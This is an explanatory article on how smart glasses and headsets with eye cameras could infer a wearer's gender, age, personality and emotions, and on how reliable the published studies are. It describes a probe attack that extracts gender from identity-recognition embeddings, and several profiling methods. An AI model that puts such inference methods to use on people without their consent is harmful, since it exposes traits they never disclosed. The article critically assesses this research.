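# Inferring gender, emotion and habits from wearable cameras and eye tracking

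## What wearable cameras record and how an inference is scored

Almost all smart glasses and mixed-reality headsets have an outward-facing camera that films roughly what the wearer sees, and some also have inward-facing cameras that film the wearer's eyes. Makers include these sensors so that wearers can take photographs, ask questions about a scene, or move through a menu by looking at it. The same recordings can also be used to guess things the wearer never disclosed, such as gender, age, mood, personality and daily habits. Researchers use the term "attribute inference" for predicting an undisclosed fact about a person from data collected for another purpose. Here the inferences are always about the wearer, not about bystanders who appear in the recording.

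Suppose someone puts on a pair of Project Aria glasses, makes lunch, walks to a pharmacy and comes home to read. Meta built these glasses for research, with sensors chosen to approximate those of future consumer models. They weigh about 75 grams, and the battery lasts for one to two hours of recording at the usual settings. Going by the sensor list that Engel, Somasundaram and colleagues (2023) give in *Project Aria*, the recording could then contain:

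- colour video from a forward-facing camera, at up to 2880 by 2880 pixels;
- black-and-white video from two wide-angle cameras, which help to work out how the head moved through each room;
- video of both eyes, typically at 320 by 240 pixels;
- sound from seven microphones;
- about 6.5 million readings from two motion sensors;
- 3,600 satellite positions, 180,000 readings of air pressure and temperature, 36,000 of the magnetic field, and 360 scans for nearby Wi-Fi and Bluetooth transmitters.

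Power and bandwidth limits prevent every sensor from running at its maximum, so the wearer picks a recording profile beforehand, and some profiles switch sensors off. Even a reduced set of sensors can reveal a lot when their data are combined. When the outward camera records a pharmacy shelf, for example, the eye cameras help show which box held the wearer's attention. In a less sensitive example from Engel and colleagues, the outward picture contains both a book and a clock, and the eye data are needed to tell whether the wearer is reading or checking the time.

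### From a picture of the eye to gaze data

The outward camera records first-person video, which researchers call "egocentric video". A person can understand it by watching it. The eye camera records a close-up of an eye, usually under infrared light, and this footage becomes useful only after several processing steps.

Software first finds the pupil and fits an ellipse to its edge. The ellipse gives the pupil's size in pixels, which the software can convert to millimetres using the distance between the eye and the camera. As the eye turns, the pupil shifts relative to the small reflections that fixed lamps leave on the cornea, and its outline changes shape. A geometric model or a neural network converts these changes into a gaze angle. Eyes differ from person to person, so the wearer may have to look at some known points while the software measures and corrects its error.

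On the first Aria glasses, eye tracking produces one line of sight per image, starting midway between the pupils, with a median error of 1.5 degrees after personal calibration. At two metres, the error is about five centimetres, small enough to tell which face across a table the wearer is looking at. At reading distance, it is about one centimetre, too large to distinguish neighbouring short words. The second generation also outputs a direction for each eye, the point where the two lines of sight meet, pupil diameter and blinks, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Meta provides further technical details of Aria Gen 2 smart glasses*.

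The stream of directions is called gaze data, and software usually divides it by speed into fixations and saccades. A fixation is a pause on one spot, when the direction stays nearly still and the person takes in information. A saccade is a fast jump to the next spot that lasts about 30 to 80 milliseconds. The camera must be fast enough to record these jumps. At 30 images a second, a short saccade can begin and end between two consecutive images, while at 120 a second it spans three or four. Programs that guess gender or mood from gaze often use summaries rather than images of the eye, such as the average length of a fixation, the speed of saccades or the number of blinks per minute.

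### Which devices film the eyes

Many camera glasses have no eye camera, so they cannot support eye-based inferences. Headsets are the main consumer products that film the eyes. Apple lists four eye-tracking cameras for its Vision Pro, along with two main cameras and six that track the surroundings. Samsung's *Introducing Galaxy XR* (2025) gives the same numbers for its own headset. Both devices also recognise the iris to unlock the device or approve a password. Eye tracking is also part of the basic controls. MacRumors' *Apple Vision Pro* describes how the wearer highlights an app by looking at it and opens it with a tap of the fingers. Samsung's *Change the reality of work* presents pupil tracking as a way to move through menus.

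Meta's current glasses for everyday wear are the Ray-Ban Meta Gen 3, which Bell (2026) tried in September for *Ray-Ban Meta Gen 3 hands-on*. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 head-worn devices, including Ray-Ban Meta, and lists eye-tracking cameras only on Microsoft's HoloLens 2, Magic Leap's headsets and Aria, none of which is an ordinary consumer product.

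Google and Samsung's competing smart glasses go on sale on 10 December 2026 from $395, as Mehta (2026) reports in *You can finally pre-order Samsung's smart glasses with Android XR*. They have a 12-megapixel camera, according to Izadi's *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair* (2026), and no display, according to Road to VR's *Google & Samsung Reveal Smart Glasses for Fall Launch*. SamMobile also lists microphones, speakers and touch-sensitive temples, but no eye camera.

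Snap's Specs are more elaborate. *Introducing SPECS Augmented Reality Glasses* (Snap, 2026) describes a standalone computer with a see-through display and a processor reserved for computer vision. iGeeksBlog's *Snap launches "Specs," a new pair of AI-powered AR glasses* lists two colour cameras and two infrared ones. The article calls the infrared cameras computer-vision cameras and mentions none for the eyes, so their presence does not imply eye tracking.

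So a guess about someone wearing Ray-Ban Metas has to come from first-person video, sound and movement. Shipments of glasses like these, without displays, rose 210% from 2023 to 2024 and more than doubled year on year in each half of 2025, according to figures from the market researcher Counterpoint that Gao and colleagues cite.

### Who holds the data

The device maker's operating system handles the images before any app does, but the maker's staff and servers do not necessarily receive them. Apple encrypts the iris data that unlocks the Vision Pro and confines it to a separate security processor. With Aria, by contrast, research partners who want Meta's gaze calculations upload the recording to Meta's servers.

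When the wearer of Google's glasses asks Gemini, Google's AI model, about a scene, the glasses send encrypted data to the phone or the cloud. In *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Google keeps these images out of AI training and ad targeting, and that the glasses are meant to blank out bystanders' faces before Gemini processes the picture. She advises testing whether they do. Even perfect face redaction would do little for the wearer's privacy, because the picture would still show the menus, street signs and pharmacy shelves that could be used to infer the wearer's habits.

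The data an app developer receives depends on the platform. Gao and colleagues found that Magic Leap 2 gives developers the raw eye-camera images, while Ray-Ban Meta offers more limited streams and routes them through a paired phone. A platform can also keep the images to itself and give developers only abstracted data, meaning processed signals such as a gaze direction or a score for a facial expression (the rules on apps' access to gaze data are covered under technical protections). An eye image contains the texture of the iris, the eyelids and some of the surrounding skin, and whoever stores it can run new software on it years later. A gaze direction contains none of this, but it still yields fixations and saccades, which may be all that a gaze-based guess requires.

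Third parties, such as advertising networks, analytics firms or employers, get whatever the maker or developer passes on. This could be a video clip, a log of gaze points, or only a guess such as "woman, 25 to 34". A company that buys only the guess has no recording to check it against, so it has to rely on someone else's account of how accurate the guess is.

### How to score a guess

Accuracy is the share of guesses that are right, and on its own it can be uninformative. In a hypothetical test with 80 men and 20 women, a program that ignores the recordings and always answers "man" is 80% accurate. This is the majority baseline, the score for always naming the most common class. A second program that uses the recordings and correctly identifies 70 of the men and 10 of the women is also 80% accurate.

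The F1 score helps to tell the two apart. It combines precision (of the people the program called women, how many are women?) with recall (of all the women, how many did it find?):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The second program labeled 20 people as women and was right about 10, so its precision is 0.5. It found 10 of the 20 actual women, so its recall and F1 score are also 0.5. The first program found no women, so its F1 score is zero.

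| | Always answers "man" | Uses the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| F1 for men | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| F1 for women | 0 | 0.50 |
| Average of the two F1 scores | 0.44 | 0.69 |

In the row for men, the common class, the program that never looks at the data scores slightly higher than the one that does. An F1 score therefore means little unless the reader knows how common each class was and either which class the score refers to or how the researchers averaged across classes.

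Small samples can also make accuracy scores misleading, and eye-tracking studies often have them. With 20 test subjects, half men and half women, each person accounts for five percentage points of accuracy, and guessing gender by coin toss would score 70% or higher about once in 17 attempts.

The most damaging mistake is to test a program on the same people it was trained on. Researchers commonly cut each participant's recording into short pieces, which turns 20 people into thousands of examples. If they then shuffle the pieces and set some aside for testing, the same people end up in both the training and test data. Eye movements are distinctive enough to identify individuals, so the program can learn to link participant 7's eye movements to the label "woman" and score very well without learning anything about women in general. A person-disjoint test prevents this by keeping everyone in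 the test data out of the training data.

For gender, age or personality, only a person-disjoint test, in which nobody appears in both the training and test data, shows how well a program works on strangers. If the program already has the wearer's answer, there is nothing left to infer. Emotion changes from hour to hour, and a headset could plausibly learn one owner's reactions over several weeks. Testing on new recordings of the same person is then fair, provided the study describes the test that way.

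Smart glasses have no common test that would make such practices standard. Eight of the ten datasets that Gao and colleagues describe come with a benchmark, which is a fixed task and test that lets researchers compare methods. The tasks include recognising activities, transcribing speech and spotting mistakes in a procedure, but none involves guessing the wearer's gender, age or emotion.

### What "gender" and "emotion" mean in a dataset

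Every score compares a program's guess with a label that someone assigned. For gender, that may be the participant, who ticked a box on a form, or an annotator, who looked at the recording and wrote down an impression. Often there are only two options, so a program trained on such data will put every wearer in one of them, including people whom neither describes. In first-person video the wearer's face is normally out of shot, so an annotator has to judge from hands, voice, clothing and the occasional mirror. A program that scores 90% against an annotator's labels agrees with the annotator nine times in ten, but it is unknown how often it would agree with the wearer.

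Emotion labels vary even more. In some experiments, participants watch a film clip and then rate their own valence (how pleasant the feeling was) and arousal (how activated they felt). Researchers may split the scale in the middle, so that a mildly pleasant moment and an ecstatic one both become "high valence". In other datasets, an annotator looks at a face and picks a word such as "happy" or "angry". Others use the emotion that the researchers meant the clip to evoke. If a bored participant smiles politely at a comedy, the self-report is boredom, the annotator writes "happy" and the clip's label is amusement. A program that is right by one of these labels could be wrong by another, so it makes no sense to rank studies by accuracy when their labels differ in this way.

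### The long list of attributes linked to the eyes

Much of the concern about eye tracking goes back to a 2020 literature review by Kröger and colleagues, which listed the kinds of personal information that research, patents and commercial products had connected with eye data. The list includes identity, mental workload, personality, cultural background, skills, age and gender, preferences, emotions, sleepiness, intoxication, and physical and mental illness. One study in the review found patterns of attention that predicted depression scores more than two years later.

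The review draws on psychology, neuroscience, medicine, experimental economics and several other fields, each with its own equipment and tasks. It does not measure how well a consumer device performs. Kröger and colleagues acknowledge that many of the methods had been tested only in controlled laboratories, and that the same eye reaction can have quite different causes. For example, a pupil may widen because of pain, interest, anger, sexual arousal or dimmer light.

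Many of the studies report that two groups differ on average, but an average difference may not be enough to guess accurately which group a person belongs to. Suppose the average length of men's and women's fixations differed by half a standard deviation, which psychologists conventionally call a medium effect. If the two groups were equally large and both followed a bell curve with the same spread, the best cut-off on that measure would sort about 60% of people correctly, compared with 50% by chance. Programs that combine dozens of measures can do better, but only a test on new people can establish how much better.

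Kröger and colleagues respond to the objection that laboratory findings overstate the danger by arguing that large companies probably have more data, expertise and money than the academics cited in their paper. This is reasonable, and it is a reason not to treat published accuracy as the upper limit. But even with more data, a program cannot determine why a pupil widened unless something else in the recording indicates the cause.

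## Gender, age and personality from eye movements

The evidence is firmest for gender, though the effect is modest. In *Predicting Gender via Eye Movements*, Haria, Al Zaidawi and Maneth (2022) wrote a program that correctly classified the gender of 65.2% of people whose data had not been used to build it. Half the sample were women, so random guessing would have been right for 50%.

### From a gaze stream to a guess

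The recordings came from 370 people who looked at actors' faces on a screen at the Science Museum in London. An eye tracker took 250 readings a second for two minutes, so each person contributed about 30,000 gaze directions. Haria and colleagues turned these into a guess as follows:

1. They smoothed the stream to remove noise.
2. They divided it by speed. A stretch slower than 20 degrees per second that lasted at least a tenth of a second counted as a fixation, and everything else counted as a saccade.
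3. They described the fixations and saccades with 67 measures, such as duration, length, speed and acceleration, and ranked these by how clearly they separated the men from the women.
4. They trained two classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new ones. One worked on fixations and the other on saccades. The final guess combined the two, with about 70% of the weight on fixations.
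5. They tested the result on a fifth of the people, whom they had kept out of training, and repeated the procedure 50 times with a new random division each time.

The best version used only two measures, the eye's highest speed within a fixation and a saccade's highest speed divided by its duration. It scored 63.7% before the weighting in step 4. With eight measures, the same type of classifier scored 59.3%, probably because it fit quirks of the people in the training data. Measurement noise also affects the tiny movements within a fixation most, so part of the difference between the groups could come from how well the tracker follows each group's eyes, for instance if mascara interferes with tracking.

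Many programs first cut the recording into windows, make one guess per window, and take the most frequent guess as the answer. In *Characterizing Personality from Eye-Tracking*, He, McKay and colleagues (2026) used windows of 1.67 seconds. Instead of summary measures, they gave the raw sequence of gaze positions, pupil sizes and speeds to a neural network that reads it both forwards and backwards. They also told the network when the tracker had lost the eyes and for how long, on the theory that people look away when they think. Every window from one person has the same label, so the number of people, not the number of windows, limits the evidence.

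A program can also start from an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network produces by compressing a recording. The network may have been built for another purpose, such as recognising the wearer. A simple classifier then estimates gender or age from those numbers.

### Why men and women might look differently

Haria and colleagues reused recordings from *Face exploration dynamics differentiate men and women* (Coutrot, Binetti and colleagues, 2016), in which 405 people of 58 nationalities watched videos of another person. Women explored the face more widely than men, and women watching actresses looked more at the eye on the left side. According to the review *How does gaze to faces support face-to-face interaction?*, the men made longer fixations and shorter saccades.

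Sammaknejad and colleagues (2017), in *Gender Classification Based on Eye Movements*, also showed people pictures of faces. Men and women did not differ in how often they fixated each part of the face, but according to the summary in *How Do Women and Men Look at the Past?*, women made more saccades from one of these parts to somewhere else. Sammaknejad and colleagues link such strategies to evidence that women are better at recognising faces. The difference could also be physical, since saccades carry information about the muscles and tissue that turn the eye. This matters for smart glasses because a habit of exploring faces will show up only when the wearer is looking at a face, while a difference in the eye muscles should also show up when they look at other things, such as a supermarket shelf.

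How much eye movements reveal about a viewer seems to depend heavily on what the viewer is shown. In *Eye Movements to Natural Images as a Function of Sex and Personality*, Mercer Moss, Baddeley and Canagarajah (2012) showed 80 images to 52 people. Women tended to look away from objects of interest, usually below them, and did so most when rating how powerful an image seemed. The researchers could classify a viewer's sex with 64% accuracy using the fixations on a single still from an action or romance film.

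There was much less evidence of gender differences on news websites. *A Deep Learning Framework for Visual Attention Prediction and Analysis* (2025) examined gaze on 20 pages and found a significant difference between men and women on only one. At the usual 5% threshold, 20 tests would produce about one such result by chance.

Even a highly significant difference between the sexes can be almost useless for guessing a person's gender. *Visual Attention to Emotional Faces in Children*, published in 2026, found that boys and girls distributed their fixations differently over the parts of a face. Chance alone would produce so large a difference less than one time in a thousand, but the effect accounted for only about 1.7% of the variation that other factors had left unexplained. The data that Haria and colleagues used have a similar problem. The average gaze path was about three times as long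 for women as for men, but the standard deviation among the women was nearly five times their average, so a few extreme recordings probably account for much of the gap.

Some inferences also require knowing what the person was looking at. *A privacy-preserving approach to streaming eye-tracking data* (David-John, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of guessing someone's race from the race of the faces they tend to look at. By contrast, eye movements alone can be enough to recognise an individual. An app that receives only gaze directions from a pair of glasses could not determine whether the wearer was looking at a face or a bus. A virtual-reality app has that information because it draws the scene itself, and its developer could choose scenes that bring out a difference.

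### Why small gender studies score higher

Haria and colleagues compared their result with the highest accuracy they knew of, 70%, from a 2019 experiment in which Sargezeh and colleagues showed pictures of indoor scenes to 20 women and 25 men. The standard deviation across five runs was 13 percentage points.

Haria and colleagues tried to reproduce these conditions by drawing 45 people from their own dataset and running the test five times. The six measures from the 2019 experiment scored only 55%. Their own two measures scored 77.5%, although the same type of classifier scored 64.0% on the full sample. Each run tested a fifth of the 45 people, so one person changes a run's score by 11 points, and five runs are too few to average this out. With 370 people, the standard deviation of a run settled at about four points, so 65% is more reliable than the higher figures from smaller groups.

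The student thesis *Classifying Sex Based On Eye Tracking Data* used recordings from a much larger sample of 1,242 visitors to the NEMO museum. It reports 70% accuracy, which was also the target set beforehand. A student project should carry less weight, but the figure is not far from that of Haria and colleagues.

### Gender inside a model built to recognise people

Some systems verify a wearer's identity from eye movements. A neural network turns a short recording into an embedding, which the system compares with one stored when the wearer signed up. In *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026) tested whether such embeddings also reveal gender. Their audit covers 11 recognition models and nine datasets of eye movements, voice, typing and walking.

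Khan and colleagues describe a simple attack. Someone with access to the recognition model collects recordings from people whose gender they know and runs them through the model to get embeddings. The attacker then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to guess gender from the embeddings, and can use it on anyone, including people who never signed up. Khan and colleagues tried four kinds of probe on each model and reported the most accurate one.

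They tested two models for eye movements, EyeKnowYouToo and DeepEyedentification. The third column of this table gives the majority baseline, calculated from the numbers of men and women that they list:

| Dataset | People | Majority baseline | EyeKnowYouToo | DeepEyedentification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GazeBase | 322 | 53.1% | 77.8% | 57.6% |
| GazeBaseVR | 407 | 53.5% | 65.5% | 61.8% |
| VR Privacy (not public) | 96 | 57.3% | 65.8% | 56.9% |

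EyeKnowYouToo led to more accurate gender predictions than DeepEyedentification on all three datasets. Its two results from virtual reality, the setting closest to a consumer headset, are almost identical to the 65.2% reported by Haria and colleagues. Apart from voice, which is a very different case, the 77.8% on GazeBase is the highest gender score here from a sample of more than 100 people with nearly balanced labels.

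The embeddings contain information about gender even though these models were trained without gender labels. EyeKnowYouToo learns to place recordings of the same person close together and recordings of different people far apart. Suppose women make longer saccades on average. Saccade length then helps the network separate Anna from Ben, even if it doesn't help separate Anna from Clara, so the network performs better if it keeps that information. Anna's and Clara's recordings end up slightly closer to each other than to Ben's. Training doesn't penalize this, and the probe only has to find the direction in which the two groups differ.

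DeepEyedentification is trained to identify people from a fixed list. Khan and colleagues suggest that this difference in training explains why it reveals less. That may well be part of the reason, but the two models also differ in design, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training. Models that recognize people well also do not always reveal their gender. One of the walking models had an error rate of only 5.4%, yet the best probe guessed gender from its embeddings with 50.6% accuracy, though that dataset contained just 53 people.

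Khan and colleagues compare every gender score with a 50% baseline, which is too low where one gender is more common. On the VR Privacy data, DeepEyedentification's 56.9% is slightly worse than always answering "man". If all 96 people were tested once, EyeKnowYouToo's 65.8% would mean about 63 correct guesses, compared with 55 for always answering "man". Khan and colleagues do not report how many people each probe was tested on, and picking the best of four probes pushes the scores up a little. Results from this small dataset may also be unsteady, since two methods intended to remove gender from DeepEyedentification's embeddings raised the probe's accuracy to 76% and 79% (such methods are covered under technical protections).

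When glasses have a microphone, the wearer's voice reveals gender more reliably than their eye movements do. Probes on the two voice models in the audit predicted gender with 86.1% and 94.8% accuracy.

### Age

An analysis of 45,696 people traced how eye movements change over a lifetime. *Age- and Sex-Based Developmental Biomarkers in Eye Movements* builds on that analysis and compares males and females among the 23,557 people whose sex was recorded. These are average differences, so they do not show how often a program would assign a new person to the right decade of age.

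On the 20 news pages in *A Deep Learning Framework for Visual Attention Prediction and Analysis*, age mattered more than gender. Age groups differed significantly on five pages, more than expected by chance. Participants aged 36 to 70 were more likely to look at headlines than at pictures, and people tended to look at pictures of others their own age. Those aged 21 to 35 more often rejected cookies, while older participants more often accepted them.

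These clues depend on what is on the page. A program could use the preference for faces of one's own age only if it knew the ages of the people in the pictures. A website can record the choice about cookies without an eye tracker, since that choice is not an eye movement.

The audit by Khan and colleagues tested whether age can be inferred from typing and walking, but not from gaze. Gaze data could plausibly reveal an adult's approximate age, given how much the eyes change over a lifetime. But the evidence here consists of differences between groups, with no accuracy figure from a large test on people not in the training data.

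### Personality

Personality studies mostly use the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood) and openness to new experiences. Participants answer a questionnaire, and researchers usually sort them into low, medium and high scorers on each trait. The program then predicts these scores from eye movements, so its results are compared with how people described themselves.

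In *Eye Movements During Everyday Behavior Predict Personality Traits*, Hoppe, Loetscher and colleagues (2018) studied this outside the laboratory. They fitted students and staff of an Australian university with a head-mounted eye tracker, gave each person five dollars and sent them to buy something at a campus shop. The recordings lasted about 12 minutes on average, and 42 were usable. From each time window, the researchers calculated 207 measures, including counts of short sequences such as a long upward saccade followed by a short fixation.

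The researchers tested the program only on people outside the training data. With three equal groups, random guessing gives an F1 score of about 33%. The program reached 48.6% for extraversion, 45.9% for agreeableness, 43.1% for conscientiousness and 40.3% for neuroticism. For openness it scored 30.8%, below chance.

Hoppe and colleagues describe four traits as reliably predictable because their confidence intervals do not overlap with those of the baselines. But they calculated these intervals by rerunning the program 100 times on the same 42 people with different random starting points, so the intervals measure the effect of the program's own randomness, not how much the score might change with 42 other people. With a sample of this size, the accuracy of random guessing would typically vary by about seven percentage points. F1 is not quite the same as accuracy, but as a rough guide, extraversion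 is about twice that amount above chance, and neuroticism is above chance by only about that amount.

The researchers also checked whether the program gave the same answer for the first and second halves of a recording. The correlation was high for extraversion (0.83) and still 0.64 for openness, even though the openness predictions were worse than chance. A program can evidently detect something stable about how a person looks around and still link it to the wrong trait. Anyone who sees such a system give the same result every day might mistake that consistency for accuracy.

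Another often-cited study, by Berkovsky and colleagues in 2019, recorded people who simply watched images and videos. Its accuracy is encouraging, according to He and colleagues, but the study had only 21 participants.

#### Attempts to repeat the result

Extraversion was also predictable in several later studies, though not all. In *Personality traits prediction based on eye movements while reading manga*, Wada (2025) tried to repeat the finding with a different everyday activity. Fifty-one students read a 13-page comic in about 90 seconds on average. Wada used nearly the same measures as Hoppe and colleagues and kept each person's data entirely in either the training or the test set. Only extraversion was predictable, with an F1 score of 0.49 for the best of three types of classifier.

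Woods and colleagues (2022), in *Twenty seconds of visual behaviour on social media gives insight into personality*, recorded people browsing their own Facebook feeds. According to Wada, their program predicted extraversion better than chance, and conscientiousness by a smaller margin. Tsigeman, Zemliak and colleagues (2024), in *AI can see you*, followed 35 adolescents through an interactive museum. Wada reports precision of 34% to 48% for four of the five traits. Chance level was 33%, so the lowest of these results is barely better than guessing.

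Other studies suggest the opposite. Wada also summarises an experiment with a shopping website, in which a program predicted every trait except extraversion with more than 70% accuracy. In *The way we look at an image or a webpage*, Le Bras, Allibe and Doré-Mazars (2024) had 91 people search and browse images and web pages. Extraversion and openness were not related to any of their measures of visual exploration, but the other three traits were. The researchers looked for straight-line relationships with single measures, so a program that combines hundreds of measures could still find something they missed. Even so, a robust sign of extraversion ought to appear more often across studies.

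The highest scores come from He and colleagues, who recorded 25 people browsing a museum's collection on an iPad. Their headline F1 scores lie between 73% and 78%, again with three groups per trait. For that test, they kept any piece of recording from appearing in both the training and test data, but the same people appeared in both. When they tested on people who weren't in the training data, the scores fell to between 63% and 74%.

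That is still about twice what random guessing would achieve, and it would be impressive in a larger study. But each of the five rounds tested only about five people, and for conscientiousness the standard deviation between rounds was 25 percentage points. He and colleagues also argue that recording when people look away improves the predictions. They tested this only with the same people in the training and test data, so the network may partly have learned how each individual looks away.

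#### The result from smart glasses

The most relevant test for smart glasses is *egoEMOTION* (Jammot, Braun and colleagues, 2025), in which 43 people wore Aria glasses while they watched clips and did everyday activities. The researchers trained models to predict whether a person was low or high on each personality trait, testing on one person at a time after training on everyone else. The average F1 score was 0.57 using all the signals from the glasses, including head movement and pulse, and 0.56 using gaze alone, compared with a random baseline of 0.53.

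Jammot and colleagues give the result as 0.57 ± 0.49. The 0.49 is large because each test has one person and one label per trait, so every guess scores either 1 or 0. A list of ones and zeros that averages 0.57 always has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so we can learn almost nothing about the program from this figure. The size of the improvement is more informative, since 0.04 corresponds to fewer than two extra correct guesses among 43 people for each trait.

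The scores for individual traits make the result look even less solid. Extraversion, the trait with the most support elsewhere, scored 0.55, the same as its baseline. Openness, which Hoppe and colleagues predicted worse than chance, scored highest at 0.70. For agreeableness, gaze alone scored 0.60, but all the glasses signals together scored 0.30, far below the baseline. Adding useful information should not lower the score, so most of these differences are probably noise. The researchers also tried two neural networks, which averaged 0.42 and 0.47 on the glasses data.

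The table compares the four studies' F1 scores for extraversion and openness, using only tests on people outside the training data. The baselines differ because Jammot and colleagues used two groups instead of three.

| Study | People | Activity | Baseline | Extraversion | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoppe and colleagues | 42 | Campus errand | about 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Wada | 51 | Reading a comic | about 0.33 | 0.49 | Not predictable |
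| He and colleagues | 25 | Browsing a museum app | about 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Jammot and colleagues | 43 | Clips and everyday activities | 0.55 and 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

### A whole profile from one film

*Eye-2-I* (Ma, Sim and colleagues, 2015) proposed inferring a viewer's profile from their eye movements as they watch a video. The intended use was in-flight entertainment. An airline that doesn't know its passengers' tastes could infer them during the first film, using a camera in the seat-back screen, and delete the profile after landing. The profile had 37 attributes: eight demographic ones, including gender, age group, religiosity and income; three personality types; and 26 interests taken from Google's advertising categories.

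Fifty-one people watched four videos of about ten minutes each in front of a desk-mounted eye tracker. After nine minutes of an animated film, the average accuracy across all attributes was 89%. At one point during a satirical video, the gender guesses were correct for everyone.

These numbers should be compared with a better baseline than the 50% that Ma and colleagues use for the average. In their sample, 76% of people were 24 or younger and 69% were Chinese. Always guessing the most common answer would be right about 66% of the time, averaged over the 11 demographic and personality attributes, and more than 90% of the time for some of the interests. Ma and colleagues do compare individual attributes with this majority baseline, and report that for every attribute, at least one of the four videos beat it. But testing four videos per attribute makes it more likely that at least one would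 beat the baseline by chance.

The test may be flawed. Ma and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of a film's more than 100 shots, then trained a final classifier to combine the answers from all the shots so far. They left one person out when training the final classifier, but they do not say whether they also left that person out when training the shot classifiers. If they did not, the shot classifiers had already been trained on that person's correct answer, and the leak would grow as more of them were combined. Accuracy would then rise as the film went on, which is what they observed, but a method that really worked would show the same pattern.

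A perfect score for gender among 51 people is also hard to reconcile with 65% among 370. Ma and colleagues call their sample a bit small for a definite conclusion. Their system also needed labelled recordings of other people watching the same film, so it could not simply be used in glasses, whose wearer sees something new every day.

### Which guesses work on strangers

Of the three, only gender has been predicted better than baseline in a sample of several hundred for people the model had not seen, and at about 65% accuracy the prediction is still wrong for about one person in three. Most of that evidence comes from people looking at screens or virtual scenes. The two measures that worked best for Haria and colleagues depend on the eye's highest speed, which a slower eye camera would record less accurately, so everyday glasses could do worse. Extraversion is the most promising personality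 trait, but predicting it failed in the one study that used smart glasses, and no other trait has been predicted consistently. Age has not yet been tested on unseen people in a sample this large.

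## Emotion from eye images, pupils and gaze

A wearer's gender and personality stay the same throughout a recording, but their mood can change within minutes, so a program that guesses emotion has to detect changes in the same person over time. The eyes and the skin around them provide several signals of emotion, but these signals all respond to other things too, such as light, mental effort and exercise.

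Much of the evidence from smart glasses comes from egoEMOTION, the experiment with Aria glasses that had little success in predicting personality but did better with emotions. On people outside the training data, the program chose among nine emotions with an average F1 score of 0.46, compared with 0.11 for random guessing. But it scored nearly as well, 0.44, using only head motion, which can be measured without a camera.

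### How egoEMOTION produced and labelled emotions

Jammot and colleagues recruited 24 women and 19 men aged 19 to 29, most of them students. Each person spent about 105 minutes in an office, wearing Aria glasses whose eye cameras took 90 images a second. For comparison, participants wore sensors on the fingers and ear and two chest belts that recorded heart activity and breathing.

In the first half, participants watched nine film clips of 40 to 72 seconds. Earlier research had found that each clip tends to produce a particular emotion, or none. For example, a clip of a man eating a worm was meant to cause disgust, and a time-lapse of the northern lights was meant to cause awe.

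In the second half, they did seven activities, each lasting two to six minutes:

- playing the mobile game Flappy Bird;
- eating three unpleasant jelly beans;
- playing Jenga with the experimenter;
- painting while listening to Elton John's "Your Song";
- writing to someone they had lost, with sad music playing;
- playing Slenderman, a horror game;
- taking turns with the experimenter at telling jokes.

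The order was random in both halves, and a video of clouds separated the tasks. After each task, participants rated their valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control they felt) on seven-point scales. They then divided 100% among amusement, contentment, excitement, awe, fear, sadness, disgust, anger and a neutral state. The option with the largest share became the correct answer for the program.

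The researchers summarised each recording with measures such as the average, range and sum of the pupil sizes. As with personality, they ran each test on one person left out of training. The table gives the average F1 score across the nine emotions for each signal on its own.

| Signal | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Head motion | 0.44 |
| Pupil size | 0.34 |
| Average brightness of the eye image | 0.34 |
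| Gaze direction | 0.25 |
| Eye image reduced to one number per frame | 0.22 |
| Brief changes in the skin and muscles around the eye | 0.14 |
| Pulse, from a sensor on the nose pad | 0.12 |
| Blinks | 0.11 |
| All signals from the glasses | 0.46 |
| All signals from the belts and the finger sensor | 0.24 |
| Random guessing | 0.11 |

### Pupils, blinks and gaze

Arousal widens the pupils whether the feeling is pleasant or not, but so do dim light and mental effort, such as difficult arithmetic. Light can change a pupil's diameter by several millimetres, whereas arousal and effort usually change it by a fraction of a millimetre.

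In egoEMOTION, pupil size alone predicted fear during the activities with an F1 score of 0.66, one of the paper's most impressive results. Screen brightness could explain it. The activity most likely to cause fear was Slenderman, a game set in dark woods, and a dark screen widens the pupils of a calm player too. Jammot and colleagues describe no correction for brightness.

Gao and colleagues describe a study that measured the pupil relative to the iris and calibrated the result for illumination. Glasses with an outward camera could estimate the surrounding light, predict how wide the pupil should be, and treat any extra width as a sign of arousal or effort. This would still not distinguish arousal from effort, because someone calmly working through a difficult calculation may have pupils as wide as someone watching an exciting film.

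Predicting emotion from blinks was no more accurate than random guessing. People blink more when their eyes are dry or tired and less when they are reading or concentrating on a game, which could easily hide any effect of emotion. The result may also be partly due to the method, since Jammot and colleagues had to build their own blink detector for the Aria recordings.

Gaze direction predicted emotion better than chance, but where people look depends heavily on the task. Film viewers follow the action, and Jenga players look at the tower. If a task makes most people feel the same way, a program can learn to associate the eye movements it produces with that feeling, even if the feeling doesn't affect how the eyes move.

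### The skin and muscles around the eye

When people smile, their cheeks often rise and narrow their eyes, and when they frown, their eyebrows come down. An eye camera may record some of these movements, but people also narrow their eyes in bright sunlight, when they can't read a sign, or when they smile out of politeness.

In egoEMOTION, changes in this region over about a ninth of a second predicted emotion barely better than random guessing. The average brightness of the eye image did as well as pupil size, although brightness has no emotional meaning of its own and could vary with eyelid position, pupil size, the fit of the glasses or light from the office window. Jammot and colleagues did not design measures for specific signs such as tears or narrowed eyes, so the images may contain more information about emotion than these scores suggest.

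Three earlier systems relied on images of the eye or part of the face. EMO (2020), by Wu and colleagues, classified images of a single eye as happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust, surprise or neutral. It adapted this classification to each wearer.

In *Do Smart Glasses Dream of Sentimental Visions?*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2022) describe EMOShip, which added a picture of what the wearer was looking at. Gaze data identify the part of the scene the wearer is attending to, and a vision-language model, an AI model that relates images to text, describes what is there. Another network combines this description with the eye image and outputs one of the same seven answers, along with an estimate of how much the scene contributed.

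With 20 participants, EMOShip was 80.2% accurate, compared with 69.4% for existing methods. In a three-week pilot outside the laboratory, 82.8% of the moments it marked as emotional were correct. This figure does not account for the emotional moments it missed.

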